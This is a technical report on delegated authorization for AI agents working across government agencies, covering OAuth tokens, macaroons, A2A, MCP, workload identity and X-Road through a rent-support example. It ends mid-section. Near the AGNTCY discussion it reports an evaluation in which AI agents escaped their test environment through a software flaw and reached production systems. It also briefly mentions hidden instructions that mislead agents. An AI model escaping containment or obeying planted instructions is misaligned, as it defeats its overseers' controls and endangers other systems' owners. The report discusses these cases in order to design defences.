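When one app uses another's data with a person's permission, it usually relies on OAuth, a set of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An authorization server issues a token to the app, and the server that holds the data checks the token before it responds. Many of these tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are lists of named fields signed by the authorization server.

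IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) lets a program trade one token for another. The Housing Agency's agent could exchange a token covering 1,200 applicants for one covering only 400, to give to a sub-agent. If the agent submits only the caseworker's token, the new token names only the caseworker, and the agent impersonates that person. If the agent also submits its own token, the new token can name the caseworker in a field called `sub` and the agent in a field called `act`, which records that the agent is acting for the caseworker. Agencies need both names because, if their logs named only the caseworker, nobody could tell afterwards which queries a person had made.

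The record can grow as agents pass work on, because each `act` entry may contain an earlier one. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that the earlier entries are only informational, and that the standard does not define how to validate the whole path. The Computing Agency could see from such a token that the Housing Agency's agent had been involved, but it could not rely on that information.

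Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as "read income", with no room for a threshold or a list of people. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines structured entries that can list the permitted actions, the kinds of data and a specific resource. The organisation that runs a service decides which values the service accepts, so the Tax Agency could add a field for the form of the answer.

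These entries can permit more than the agency writing them intended. Under IETF's *oauth-rar* (2022), a draft of the same standard, an entry with several values in several fields covers every combination of those values. For example, the Housing Agency may want its agent to compare incomes with a threshold and to read addresses. If it writes one entry with the actions "compare" and "read" and the data types "income" and "address", that entry also permits the agent to read incomes. To avoid this, the agency has to write one entry for comparing incomes and another for reading addresses.

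Within one agency, a request may pass through a dozen programs before one of them opens a file. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a signed token that carries the details of one transaction, unchanged, to all of them. In the paper's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares. The token's scope is "trade.stocks", and a separate field fixes the action, the stock and the quantity. For the rent-support check, that field would fix the question, the threshold and the list of applicants. A program can exchange the token for a narrower one but not a broader one. If the token service cannot determine the scope of a token it receives, it must reject the request rather than treat the scope as unlimited.

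Agencies using the draft would need a series of tokens for a 24-hour job, because each token should last minutes at most. Under the draft, recipients are also to ignore any top-level field they do not understand. If the Housing Agency's limit of one answer per person is in a field that a Tax Agency server does not recognise, the server accepts the token without enforcing the limit or reporting an error. The Tax Agency would therefore have to test that each server enforces each limit.

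### Crossing from one agency to another

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain. To cross into another, its authors recommend the method that Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) describe in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. In the rent-support check, it would work like this:

1. The Housing Agency's agent gives its token to its own agency's authorization server and names the Tax Agency's authorization server as the destination.
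2. The Housing Agency's server signs a short-lived grant for that destination.
3. The agent presents the grant to the Tax Agency's authorization server.
4. The Tax Agency's server checks the signature with the Housing Agency's public key, applies its own policy and issues its own access token.
5. The agent uses the access token to ask the income question.

The Tax Agency's data servers never have to accept a Housing Agency token, and the Tax Agency decides what its own token permits. This fits the legal position, since the request gives the Tax Agency no new powers. The Tax Agency's server must refuse a grant if it cannot identify the person the grant concerns, so the agency needs some record of the Housing Agency's officials.

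The draft recommends that each grant name a single destination, so that the Tax Agency's server can't present the Housing Agency's grant to the Computing Agency. To order computing, the Tax Agency's server signs a new grant, and the Computing Agency learns only the information about the rent-support check that the server copies into that grant.

That copying step can protect privacy. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. A related proposal lets the authorization server read a full transaction token, remove the internal details and put the rest into a grant. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) reports that the proposal's editors circulated two revisions in summer 2026.

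The chaining draft does not define how to write the copied limits and leaves the two organisations to agree on what they mean. "Income" could mean a person's earnings before or after deductions. If the Housing Agency means one and the Tax Agency means the other, some of the 1,200 answers will be wrong even though every signature is valid.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a more specific version that organisations could use if their systems share a sign-on service. The sign-on service signs the grant, and the receiving organisation still decides whether to accept it and what its own token will permit. This would suit a government with one staff sign-on. But the design mainly lets one app reach a user's data in another app, and the caseworker has no data in the Tax Agency's systems, so the permission would have to come from the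 Tax Agency's policy.

These specifications are at different stages:

| Specification | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange | Published standard since January 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard since May 2023 |
| Identity chaining | Version 17 (July 19, 2026), approved and waiting for final editing |
| Transaction tokens | Version 11 (July 30, 2026), agreed by the working group and due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
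| Identity-assertion grant | Version 04 (May 21, 2026), a working-group document with an expiry date of November 22, 2026 |

Software for identity chaining already exists. The IETF's approval record mentions many implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server.

### Narrowing a token without a server

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, describes token exchange as suitable for centrally managed networks. For looser networks, it points to macaroons and Biscuit, two token formats whose holders can add limits on their own.

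Google researchers introduced macaroons, a credential format, in 2014. Macaroons use a keyed hash, a function H(k, m) that turns a secret key k and a message m into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a message or recover the key from the code.

Suppose the Tax Agency issues a macaroon for its own income service. It has a secret key K that it shares with no one.

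1. It chooses an identifier n for the token and computes s₀ = H(K, n).
2. It adds the limit c₁, "for rent support only", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁).
3. It adds the limit c₂, "the 1,200 listed applicants", and computes s₂ = H(s₁, c₂).
4. It sends n, c₁, c₂ and s₂ to the Housing Agency's agent, but not K, s₀ or s₁.

Each code serves as the key for the next. To restrict a sub-agent to requests about only 400 people, the Housing Agency's agent writes the limit c₃, "applicants 1 to 400", and computes s₃ = H(s₂, c₃). It gives the sub-agent n, the three limits and s₃. When the sub-agent presents them, the Tax Agency starts from K and recomputes the codes in order. If the last code equals s₃, nobody has changed the limits, and the agency then checks that the request satisfies all of them.

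To remove c₃, the sub-agent would have to present s₂, but it has only s₃ and can't reverse the hash. To change c₁, it would need s₀. It can add a looser limit, such as "applicants 1 to 1,200", but the request must still satisfy c₃.

The protection fails if the sub-agent can get the earlier token. An AI agent that passes its whole working memory to a sub-agent might include s₂, which would let the sub-agent ask about all 1,200 people. Ordinary software should therefore create the narrower token and keep the earlier one out of the text that the agents read.

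### Why agencies need public keys

The Tax Agency can check this macaroon because the agency issued it. It can't check one that the Housing Agency issued as evidence of its own purpose, because that would require the Housing Agency's secret key. If the two agencies shared the key, either could create tokens that appeared to come from the other, and an auditor could not tell which agency had written a request. Sharing keys would also be laborious, because fifty agencies would need 1,225 of them, one for each pair.

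Macaroons offer a partial solution. The Tax Agency can add a limit that another service has to confirm, such as "only with proof of approval from the Housing Agency's approval service". The Housing Agency's agent then collects a second macaroon from that service and presents both. But the Tax Agency and the approval service still need a secure way to exchange keys.

Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead of keyed hashes. The Housing Agency signs a first block that contains the limits and a new public key, and gives its agent the token and the matching private key. To narrow the token, the agent adds a block with an extra limit and a second public key, and signs the block with the private key it received. It then gives a sub-agent the longer token and the second private key, but keeps the first private key. The sub-agent can't remove the last block, because using the shorter token would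 require the first private key.

The Tax Agency needs only the Housing Agency's ordinary public key to check all of this. It uses that key to verify the first block, which contains the key that verifies the second, and so on. However, the keys inside a Biscuit are temporary and do not normally identify anyone, so the Tax Agency can see that somebody narrowed the token but not who.

In a signed delegation grant, both parties are identifiable. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, proposes grants in which a delegator signs a statement of what a particular delegate may do and ties it to the delegate's key. The recipient runs a check with five inputs:

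**Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false**

For the rent-support check, C would contain the credentials that show the requesting official's office, and π would be the proof that the Housing Agency's agent controls its key. Δ would be the ordered list of grants from the official to the agent. P would be the Tax Agency's policy, including which Housing Agency officials it accepts as the start of a chain of grants, and S would be current information on whether anyone has withdrawn a credential or grant. The result is true only if every part is valid and each grant stays within the limits of the one before. The framework is conceptual. Despite the paper's title, it treats blockchain as optional, so an agency could store the same records in an ordinary database.

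### The rent-support check as a series of tokens

Suppose the requesting official signs the request at 09:00 on Monday. The tokens could then contain the following:

| Field | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From | Requesting official | Housing Agency's agent | Tax Agency's agent | Tax Agency's agent |
| To | Housing Agency's agent | Tax Agency's agent | A Tax Agency sub-agent | Computing Agency's agent |
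| Purpose | Rent support | Rent support | Rent support | Rent support |
| Records | 1,200 named applicants | The same 1,200 | Applicants 1 to 400 | The same 1,200, under a job number |
| Answer | Yes or no: 2025 income below $40,000? | The same | The same | None |
| Count | One answer per person | One answer per person | One answer per person | One job, up to $5,000 |
| Expiry | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 08:00 | Monday 20:00 | Tuesday 06:00 |

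The names probably will not fit in the token. A list of 1,200 nine-digit taxpayer numbers takes up about 12,000 characters, or roughly 16,000 after the encoding that JSON Web Tokens use. Tokens are normally sent in a message header, where many web servers accept only about 8,000 characters by default. The agent can send the list in the body of the message and put a digest of it in the token. A digest shows whether two lists are identical but not whether one contains the other, so the Tax Agency has to keep the original list to check that a shorter one contains only entries from it.

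If the scope of a token is the set of everything it permits, each new token must satisfy the subset rule:

**Scope(i + 1) ⊆ Scope(i)**

The symbol ⊆ means that the previous token already permitted everything the new one permits. Software can compare the tokens field by field. Token 2 passes because it has the same purpose, people, question and count as Token 1 and expires an hour earlier. Token 3 passes because its 400 applicants are all on the list of 1,200. The check would fail if the Housing Agency's agent added a name to Token 2 or changed the answer to "exact income".

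Token 4 fails when the software compares it with Token 2, because nothing in the Housing Agency's request permits spending. Token 3 passes but still can't open a tax file, since nobody at the Housing Agency could give away a right to read one. At this point in the chain, the Tax Agency has to add signed grants of its own:

- In a release grant, the releasing official permits the Tax Agency's agent to read the 2025 income records of the 1,200 applicants, and to return one yes-or-no answer about each to the Housing Agency for rent support, until 08:00 on Tuesday.
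- In a spending grant, the funds official permits the agent to order up to $5,000 of computing for this job until 06:00 on Tuesday.

The sub-agent may then do only what both Token 2 and the release grant allow. The $5,000 in Token 4 must fall within the spending grant, while Token 4's purpose, records and expiry must still fall within Token 2. The subset rule applies separately to the authority each agency grants, because a request between agencies draws authority from both.

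The rule compares a token only with the one it came from. If the Tax Agency's agent gave the same 400 names to two sub-agents, both tokens would pass, and each sub-agent could ask about every person once. The limit of one answer per person holds only if the Tax Agency records which people it has already answered about. A shared budget requires the same kind of record.

### Stolen and repeated tokens

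Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments about its concept paper on agent identity, warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Suppose Token 2 is a bearer token and leaks into a log at noon on Monday. For the next 20 hours, a thief could ask the income question about all 1,200 applicants. The thief would learn only a yes or a no about each, but the queries would use up the permitted answers, and the Tax Agency would then refuse the Housing Agency's agent.

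Using a captured token again is known as replay. Tulshibagwale and colleagues state that their transaction tokens do not resist it, which is one reason the tokens are short-lived. A server can store each token's transaction number and refuse a second use, but this is difficult when several copies of a program run without shared memory. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also suggest short lifetimes and single use for grants that cross between domains, and say the receiving server can require the program presenting a grant to prove its identity.

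Binding a token to a key gives stronger protection. The authorization server puts a digest of the agent's public key into the token, and the agent signs every request with its private key. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. In one common method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the signature covers the request's type and web address, the time and a unique number. According to NIST, DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft. DPoP does not sign the body of the message, so the token still needs the digest of the list of applicants. Schwenkschuster and colleagues acknowledge that bearer tokens remain the type most organisations use.

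A key does not help if the attacker misleads the agent instead of stealing from it. An agent that follows a hidden instruction signs the harmful request with its own key, so the signature is valid. Only the token's scope and the Tax Agency's own checks then limit the damage.

If Token 2 is bound to the key of the Tax Agency's agent, a sub-agent can't use a copy of it. The sub-agent needs a token bound to its own key, which it can get from the authorization server or through a signed grant that names that key. This helps an agency tell which agent made each query, because the agents can't simply share a token.

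### Choosing between the two designs

| | Server issues each token | Holder narrows the token |
|---|---|---|
| Offline use | Agents need to reach a server at every hand-over | Agents can pass on work without a connection to the issuer |
| Withdrawal | The server stops issuing tokens, and short-lived ones soon expire | Copies work until they expire, unless the recipient consults a list of withdrawn tokens |
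| Privacy | The server can remove details at each hand-over, but sees every hand-over | The recipient sees all the limits that earlier holders added |
| Cost | A reliable server and a short delay for each token | New software, and tokens that grow with each hand-over |

South sees the delay as the main drawback of token exchange, and lists simpler revocation and central control of policy as its advantages. For the rent-support check, the delay hardly matters. Even if each exchange took a tenth of a second and the agent requested a separate token for every applicant, it would wait two minutes in total. An outage would be worse, since no agent could pass on work until the server was running again.

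Tokens that agents narrow offline are harder to withdraw, because the issuer may not know that the narrower copies exist. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a token permits, so that the possible damage stays predictable if a withdrawal arrives late. Like the limit on answers, this limit works only if the server that performs the operations counts them.

The difference in privacy is probably more important for agencies. If the Tax Agency's agent extended the Housing Agency's Biscuit to order computing, the Computing Agency would see every limit in it, including the income threshold and any names. Nobody could delete those details without breaking the signatures. An authorization server can replace them with a job number, but the Computing Agency then has only the Tax Agency's word that the job serves a rent-support request. The Biscuit would have proved that the Housing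 Agency issued one. As a compromise, the requesting official can sign a digest of the request for the Computing Agency to store. An auditor with access to the original request can later confirm that it matches the digest.

On balance, tokens from an authorization server seem the better choice for delegation between agencies, because each agency has to apply its own law and keep its own records, and the server is a convenient place to do both. The officials' signed grants should accompany the tokens as evidence. Offline narrowing is more useful within a single agency, where an agent may start many sub-agents that each run for a few seconds, and the same organisation issues and checks every token.

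### Proposals for AI agents

South found that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent stays within one trust domain and completes its task while the user waits. The standards may fall short when agents cross domains, work unattended or serve several people with different permissions. DeCock cites one count of more than 70 drafts proposed since then to the IETF's OAuth working group, many of them related to agents.

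Several of these drafts address the weak record of who acted for whom. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims for one consistent way to describe an agent that acts for a person across organisations. Prasad and colleagues define six ways of recording the chain of agents, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient can see and whether the recipient can verify it. An agency could disclose the full chain within its own systems and show outsiders less.

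*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds two fields to transaction tokens, one for the agent that is acting and one for the person or system that started the work. The proposal needs no new type of token, so an agency that already uses transaction tokens could adopt it fairly easily. But a single field for whoever started the work would not be enough for the Tax Agency, whose token would need to record both the caseworker who started the check and the releasing official whose approval lets the agent open the files. All three proposals are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed.

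Researchers have also built limits into tokens for agents, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys this work. One system, AIP, uses signed credentials to tie an agent's authority to specific calls. CAPMAS chooses permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then puts them into macaroons. In SUDP, a separate program keeps the credentials, checks that the user approved the exact operation and carries it out itself, so no one can steal a credential from the agent. Bounded Agents tracks each session's history and budget, but its guarantee assumes that the system decides on one action at a time.

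The survey compares these systems by what they control and what they assume, so it gives an agency little help in choosing by speed or error rate. It does identify an important weakness: cryptography can stop later agents from widening a scope, but if an AI model chose the first scope, it may have been too wide from the start. A model might match "check eligibility for rent support" with "read income data", and every later token would carry the same mistake even if the cryptography worked as designed. For requests between agencies, it is safer to have officials approve a fixed template and let the agent fill in only the names and the deadline.

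Ibrahim and Li object to tokens more generally because a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, while agents may come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They propose a live graph of delegations, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", that software consults before each action. This could work well inside one agency. Between agencies, each would have to open its graph to the other's queries or agree on a shared one. A token's fixed contents are also useful between agencies because they show exactly what the officials approved. If the Housing Agency's agent thinks of a new question halfway through the job, the Tax Agency should refuse it until an official has approved a new request.

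## What agent-to-agent protocols settle between agencies and what they leave open

Even with the right tokens, the Housing Agency's agent has to find the Tax Agency's agent, send its request in a form that agent accepts, and find out what happened to the request. Two open protocols cover this work. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, lets one AI agent give another a task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data sources.

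### One request under A2A

A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026. Its specification calls the requesting agent the "client" and the responding agent the "server". In the income check, the Housing Agency's agent is the client.

The client agent starts by downloading the Tax Agency's Agent Card, a file at a standard location on the agency's web domain. The card describes the agent, its skills, its address and the credentials it accepts. Authenticated clients can request an extended card, so the Tax Agency does not have to list every skill publicly.

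The card can carry a digital signature, which lets the client check that the card came from the domain it names, but not that the domain belongs to the Tax Agency. An impostor could sign a card on its own domain, so somebody at the Housing Agency has to supply the right domain in advance.

Next, the client authenticates. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, lists a simple API key as one possible method, and agencies can require something stronger. An early version of A2A already left clients to obtain their credentials outside the protocol and send them with every request. The server must reject invalid credentials and must not reveal the existence of anything the client has no right to see. A refusal about an applicant should therefore not disclose whether that person has a tax file.

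The client then sends a message containing text, files or structured data. A2A labels the sender "user" even when it is an AI agent, so a log entry with that label doesn't show that a human was involved. The server can answer at once or open a task with its own identifier and status. By default, the client waits until the task ends or pauses. For a 24-hour job, it can ask for an immediate reply and check the task later, or give the server an address for updates. The server must check access whenever a caller tries to read or cancel a task, so another agency's agent can't fetch the answers by guessing the identifier.

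The specification doesn't require servers to check for duplicate messages, though a server may use a message's identifier to recognise them. If the Tax Agency's agent orders $2,000 of computing, gets no reply and sends the order again, a Computing Agency server without this check will run the job twice.

A server can pause a task when it needs authority it does not have. Suppose the Computing Agency's agent finds that nobody has approved the $5,000. It changes the task's status to "authorization required", and the Tax Agency's agent, as the client, has to obtain the approval. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post by AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, explains that an agent in the middle of a chain may then pause its own task in the same way. The request for approval passes back along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide.

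In a company, the person who set the goal can often also approve the extra step. In the rent-support check, the request for approval would go back to the caseworker, who has no power over the Tax Agency's budget. The Tax Agency should instead send such requests to its own funds official and tell the Housing Agency's agent only that the task is waiting.

A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone withdraws it. Agents must not treat the pause itself as permission or assume that a credential obtained during it covers later messages on the same task. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes answering the pause with verifiable credentials, signed claims that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The funds official's approval could take that form, but the two agencies would still have to agree on what it permits.

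The server returns its result as an artifact, which for the income check would be a list of 1,200 yes-or-no answers. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A2A defines a signature for Agent Cards but not for messages or artifacts. The connection protects the answers in transit, but unless the agencies added a signature themselves, they have only their own logs to show an auditor later who produced the list.

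The agencies also have to use compatible versions of the agent-to-agent protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, lists operations and task states that were renamed between the 2025 versions and version 1.0. Each request can state its version, and a server that doesn't support that version returns an error.

### Where a legal purpose or an approval could go

A2A has no field for a legal basis, a purpose or an official's approval. Several general fields could hold them:

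| A2A field | What the agencies could put there | What remains for them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Skill on the Agent Card | The permissions the Tax Agency requires for an income check | Enforce them, because a request does not name the skill it uses |
| Message content | The question, the applicants and the housing rule, as structured data | Agree on the format and check each entry |
| Metadata | A purpose code, case numbers and a digest of the signed approval | Define an extension that gives these entries a fixed meaning |
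| Context identifier | One label for all tasks in the same rent-support check | Verify the connection by other means, since anyone can copy a label |
| Credential sent with the request | A token that contains the limits of the request | Decide whether the token permits this action |
| Status message during a pause | The approval that is missing and the office that can give it | Send the request to that office |

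Metadata is the most promising place to state a purpose, because A2A lets agents define extensions, which are extra sets of fields with agreed meanings. The Tax Agency could write an extension for requests between agencies, with fields for the legal authority, the case number and the officials' approvals. If its Agent Card marks the extension as required, its server can reject clients that don't support it. An optional extension would be risky, because a server that doesn't recognise it processes the request without it.

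An extension must not bypass the server's own security checks. The server should still look up any approval mentioned in the metadata or verify the official's signature. The signed grant should preferably arrive separately, because AGNTCY advises against putting sensitive credentials in metadata.

Because the request doesn't name the operation, the Tax Agency's agent also has to infer what the Housing Agency wants. "Please confirm that these applicants qualify on income" could be a request to make the agreed comparison with $40,000 or to decide what counts as income. Conventional software can't block the second reading unless the request specifies which one the sender meant.

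AGNTCY proposes an extension, not yet registered, in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. The declaration could narrow the client's existing permissions but not expand them. If the Housing Agency's agent declared "compare 2025 income" and then asked about a landlord, the Tax Agency could reject the message on arrival. This still relies on the receiving agent to notice the mismatch, and a cleverly worded message could mislead it. The Tax Agency would therefore also need to enforce limits when its agent opens a file.

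The server's developers also make most other choices about authority. A2A requires an authorization check, but the developers set its boundaries and choose whether to base it on the skill, the attempted action, the data or the token's scope. Two agencies can therefore both comply with A2A and still apply incompatible rules about who may ask for what.

### What AGNTCY adds

AGNTCY, which Cisco started, lets agencies establish whose agent they are dealing with, and has separate rules on what that agent may do. Each agent gets an identifier based on the identity provider its organisation already uses, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID, or one that the organisation issues itself. It also gets an Agent Badge, a signed credential that contains the agent's description. The Housing Agency could verify the badge of a Tax Agency agent without prior contact between the two agencies. That would confirm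 who published the description, but the Housing Agency would still have to decide whether to trust the issuer.

The rules are called task-based access control. An administrator allows or denies each tool for a calling agent and can mark some tools as needing approval. The software checks these rules at every call, so if the Tax Agency removes a tool at 14:00, the change applies to the next call. Limits set in a token issued that morning might instead remain in force until the token expires. When a tool needs approval, the software stops the call and sends a notice to a registered device, showing a human the calling agent, the receiving agent and the tool.

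The current rules determine which tools an agent may call, regardless of the task. If the Tax Agency allows the Housing Agency's agent to call "compare income", the agent may also call it for purposes other than rent support. AGNTCY calls this standing authority and wants to add authority limited to a single task.

The post's proposal includes a signed authorization that names the task, the agents, the permitted action and the resource, and that expires with the task. In the post's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and another agent concludes that a payment service needs restarting. Reading the logs required no approval, but the restart does, so the second agent pauses and the engineer receives a request to approve that one action. The engineer can judge whether the restart serves the original goal, which software can't do because the goal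 is written in ordinary prose. The authorization itself can therefore restrict only the action and resource it names.

Three parts of this are still missing: the extension for declaring an operation, a connection between AGNTCY's approval notices and A2A's pause, and a format for the authorization. The engineer's case is also easier than an agency's, because one person set the goal and can permit the restart. For the rent-support check, the authorization would need separate entries for the caseworker's task, the releasing official's approval and the funds official's limit.

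AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents were told to solve a benchmark. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows how far an agent may go for a legitimate goal. It is weaker evidence for task-specific permissions, because an agent that breaks out through a software flaw bypasses the permission check. Such permissions would help mainly when an agent misuses credentials it holds properly.

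### The same question as an MCP tool call

Under MCP, the Tax Agency would offer the income comparison as a tool, and the Housing Agency's agent would call it. The tool's published input format could require the applicant's taxpayer number, a case number and the cited housing rule. The Tax Agency's server could then refuse any call that omitted one of them.

The agent first learns from the Tax Agency's MCP server which authorization server issues its tokens. It identifies itself there, obtains a token, uses it to call the tool and receives the answer. The current revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, an updated version of the standard behind most tokens. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), did not specify how the authorization server works, including whether the agency runs it together with the data server or separately.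 Whether housing law and tax law permit the call falls within that unspecified part.

MCP describes the client as acting on behalf of a "resource owner", the person who can grant access to the data. The caseworker does not own the tax records, so the Tax Agency could have its own authorization server act on behalf of the releasing official. The server would then have to apply that official's approval instead of showing the caseworker a consent screen.

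A client can request further permissions during a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarifies that clients should preserve the scopes they requested earlier when they do so. This is convenient for long tasks, but the agent's authority grows with each request. Between agencies, it would be safer to issue a separate token for each new permission, so that a sub-agent sent to fetch one extra item doesn't also receive everything approved before.

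MCP has a clear advantage for the income check because every call names its tool, so software can apply a rule before an AI model interprets anything. If the tool is a simple yes-or-no program, the Tax Agency may not need an AI agent for the check. A2A is more useful when the other agency has to plan the work, wait for an official or send partial results, as the Computing Agency might for a large job. An optional MCP extension for long-running tasks that can pause for input may narrow the difference.

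### How an agency recognises another agency's agents

Both protocols assume that the server can recognise the client. Usually, somebody registers each agent with the other organisation's authorization server and exchanges a secret with that server. If fifty agencies each ran ten agents, and every agent needed access to all the other agencies, the agencies would have to maintain 24,500 registrations.

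A proposed internet standard, Client ID Metadata Documents, would remove most of this work. The agent uses a web address on its agency's domain as its identifier and publishes its name and public keys at that address. The Tax Agency's server reads the page and checks that the agent holds the matching private key. MCP's current revision recommends this method. The method establishes only which domain controls the agent, so the Tax Agency still needs a reliable list of government domains.

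Certificates can do the same job without a web page. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation or program. The US government already uses linked certificate authorities so that one agency can verify another's employee smart cards. However, employee certificates can last for years, while a sub-agent may exist for a few minutes.

Workload identities suit such short lives better. A workload is a running program, and a July 2026 IETF (2026) draft treats an AI agent as one. In SPIFFE, a widely used framework for these identities, agencies could recognise one another's agents as follows:

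1. The Housing Agency's identity service checks which program is running and where, and gives it a short-lived certificate in the name of the rent-support agent.
2. The Housing Agency publishes the public keys that others need to verify its certificates.
3. An administrator at the Tax Agency accepts those keys, but only for names within the Housing Agency's trust domain.
4. When the two agents connect, each presents its certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
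5. The Tax Agency's software looks up what the rent-support agent may request.

This arrangement is called federation because each agency keeps its own identity service and accepts the other's keys. The restriction in the third step prevents the Housing Agency from issuing a certificate in the Computing Agency's name. The last step remains a separate decision. A workload certificate doesn't show whether a hidden instruction has misled the agent.

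Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said on August 10, 2026 that the US government had no unified identity system for AI agents across agencies (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026). He called for something like a digital birth certificate for each agent and said his office would begin piloting identity tools in the fall.

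Cossa considers a common identity system the only way to succeed, but he was speaking about a community whose agencies already share networks and security rules. For civilian agencies with separate legal duties, federation seems a better fit, since the Tax Agency can stop accepting one agency's keys without disrupting the others. A common system would still help with naming, because an auditor could follow one agent through several agencies' logs.

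### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST is addressing the problem as it arises within a single organisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to show how existing identity standards work with AI agents. The February concept paper's questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey what it intends to do, and how to link its identity to a human who approves its work.

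The paper's planned focus was organisations that control both the agents and the systems those agents use. External agents from untrusted sources were left to possible later phases. It is unclear whether another federal agency's agent would fall into that group, because it is external but hardly untrusted in the way an unknown program from the internet is. The three suggested uses were helping staff with everyday work, analysing security information and developing software, all of which can take place within one agency. The paper's list of standards included MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE but not A2A.

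The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November 10 conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026). In reply to a separate NIST request about the security of AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned that people expect fine-grained control from identity systems that are still maturing.

In its August post on the comments, NIST recommended that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. People often share their own passwords with agents instead. NIST also pointed to AuthZEN, a standard way for a program to ask a separate policy service whether to allow an action. A Tax Agency server could use it to check A2A and MCP requests in the same way, with the same service.

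*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series, followed on October 27 and covers the principles behind a lasting design. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage when Galluzzo spoke in November. NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide documenting a working example built from commercial products. Unless the project expands its scope, the guide will help the Housing Agency manage its own agent, but the Tax Agency will have to work out for itself how to deal with that agent.

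### X-Road as a working precedent

Estonian public bodies have sent each other signed requests since 2001. The country's data exchange layer, X-tee, runs on X-Road, software that Finland and Iceland also use. X-Road handles several problems that A2A leaves to implementers, although it wasn't designed for AI agents.

Each member organisation registers its information systems and connects them through a security server, a gateway that signs, encrypts and records messages. The Estonian Information System Authority admits members and distributes a signed list of the members, their servers and the certificate services they may use. Data travels directly between members' servers.

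On X-Road, the Tax Agency would offer a service that reports only whether a person's 2025 income was below $40,000, and it would give the Housing Agency's rent-support system access to that service. When a query arrives, the Tax Agency's security server verifies the Housing Agency's signature and checks that the rent-support system has access to the service. It then returns the answer with the Tax Agency's signature. The central authority runs the network but doesn't approve individual queries, and membership alone doesn't give an agency access to any service.

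Both security servers keep a record of the signed messages, and a trusted timestamping service confirms when they existed. If the Housing Agency later denied asking about an applicant, the Tax Agency could produce the signed query. Estonians can also use an online data tracker to see which public bodies have consulted their records, though only for databases that take part.

X-Road leaves it to each member to control which people can send queries on its behalf. The Housing Agency has to identify its own staff and decide which of them may use the rent-support system. A query can include the official's identifier and a reference to the case that prompted it, but both are optional and X-Road doesn't verify them. The gateway signs queries automatically with the organisation's key, so a signature isn't evidence that the official saw the query.

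If the Housing Agency replaced its conventional rent-support software with an AI agent, the Tax Agency might not notice. The agent could call only the services already open to the old software, which is a useful limit on an agent that plans its own steps. It could still use those services to request data on anyone at any time. The Tax Agency would have to build the case-number check and the limit of one answer per person into the service itself.

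X-Road and A2A could probably work together. X-Road carries ordinary web requests, and A2A can run over these, so X-Road's security servers could sign and record an A2A message like any other. Live updates and notices would be harder, because X-Road is designed to return one response to each request. Each agency would probably have to register a separate service to receive notices from the other.

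With X-Road, countries can also trust each other's members without sharing a single identity system. Estonia and Finland linked their networks in 2018 by each accepting the other's signed list of members. A Finnish body still can't query an Estonian database until the database's owner gives it access to a service.

The central classifier that Estonia plans for its Bürokratt assistants would add a step before such a query. It would choose an assistant by subject, but this would not give the assistant a right to another institution's records. If a tenant asked whether they qualify for rent support, the classifier would send the question to the housing assistant, which could obtain the tenant's income only through a service that the tax authority had already opened to it. An official at the tax authority would have to decide beforehand whether an AI agent may use that service and which of its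 queries a human must approve.

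## Whose human approval counts

When an AI agent needs permission for a step, most agent software asks the person who started the task. In the rent-support check, that is the caseworker, who would see a button to "allow" access to 1,200 people's tax records. Clicking it would have no legal effect, because Housing Agency caseworkers have no authority over tax data, but the agent might still treat the click as permission and carry on.

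### What each person can approve

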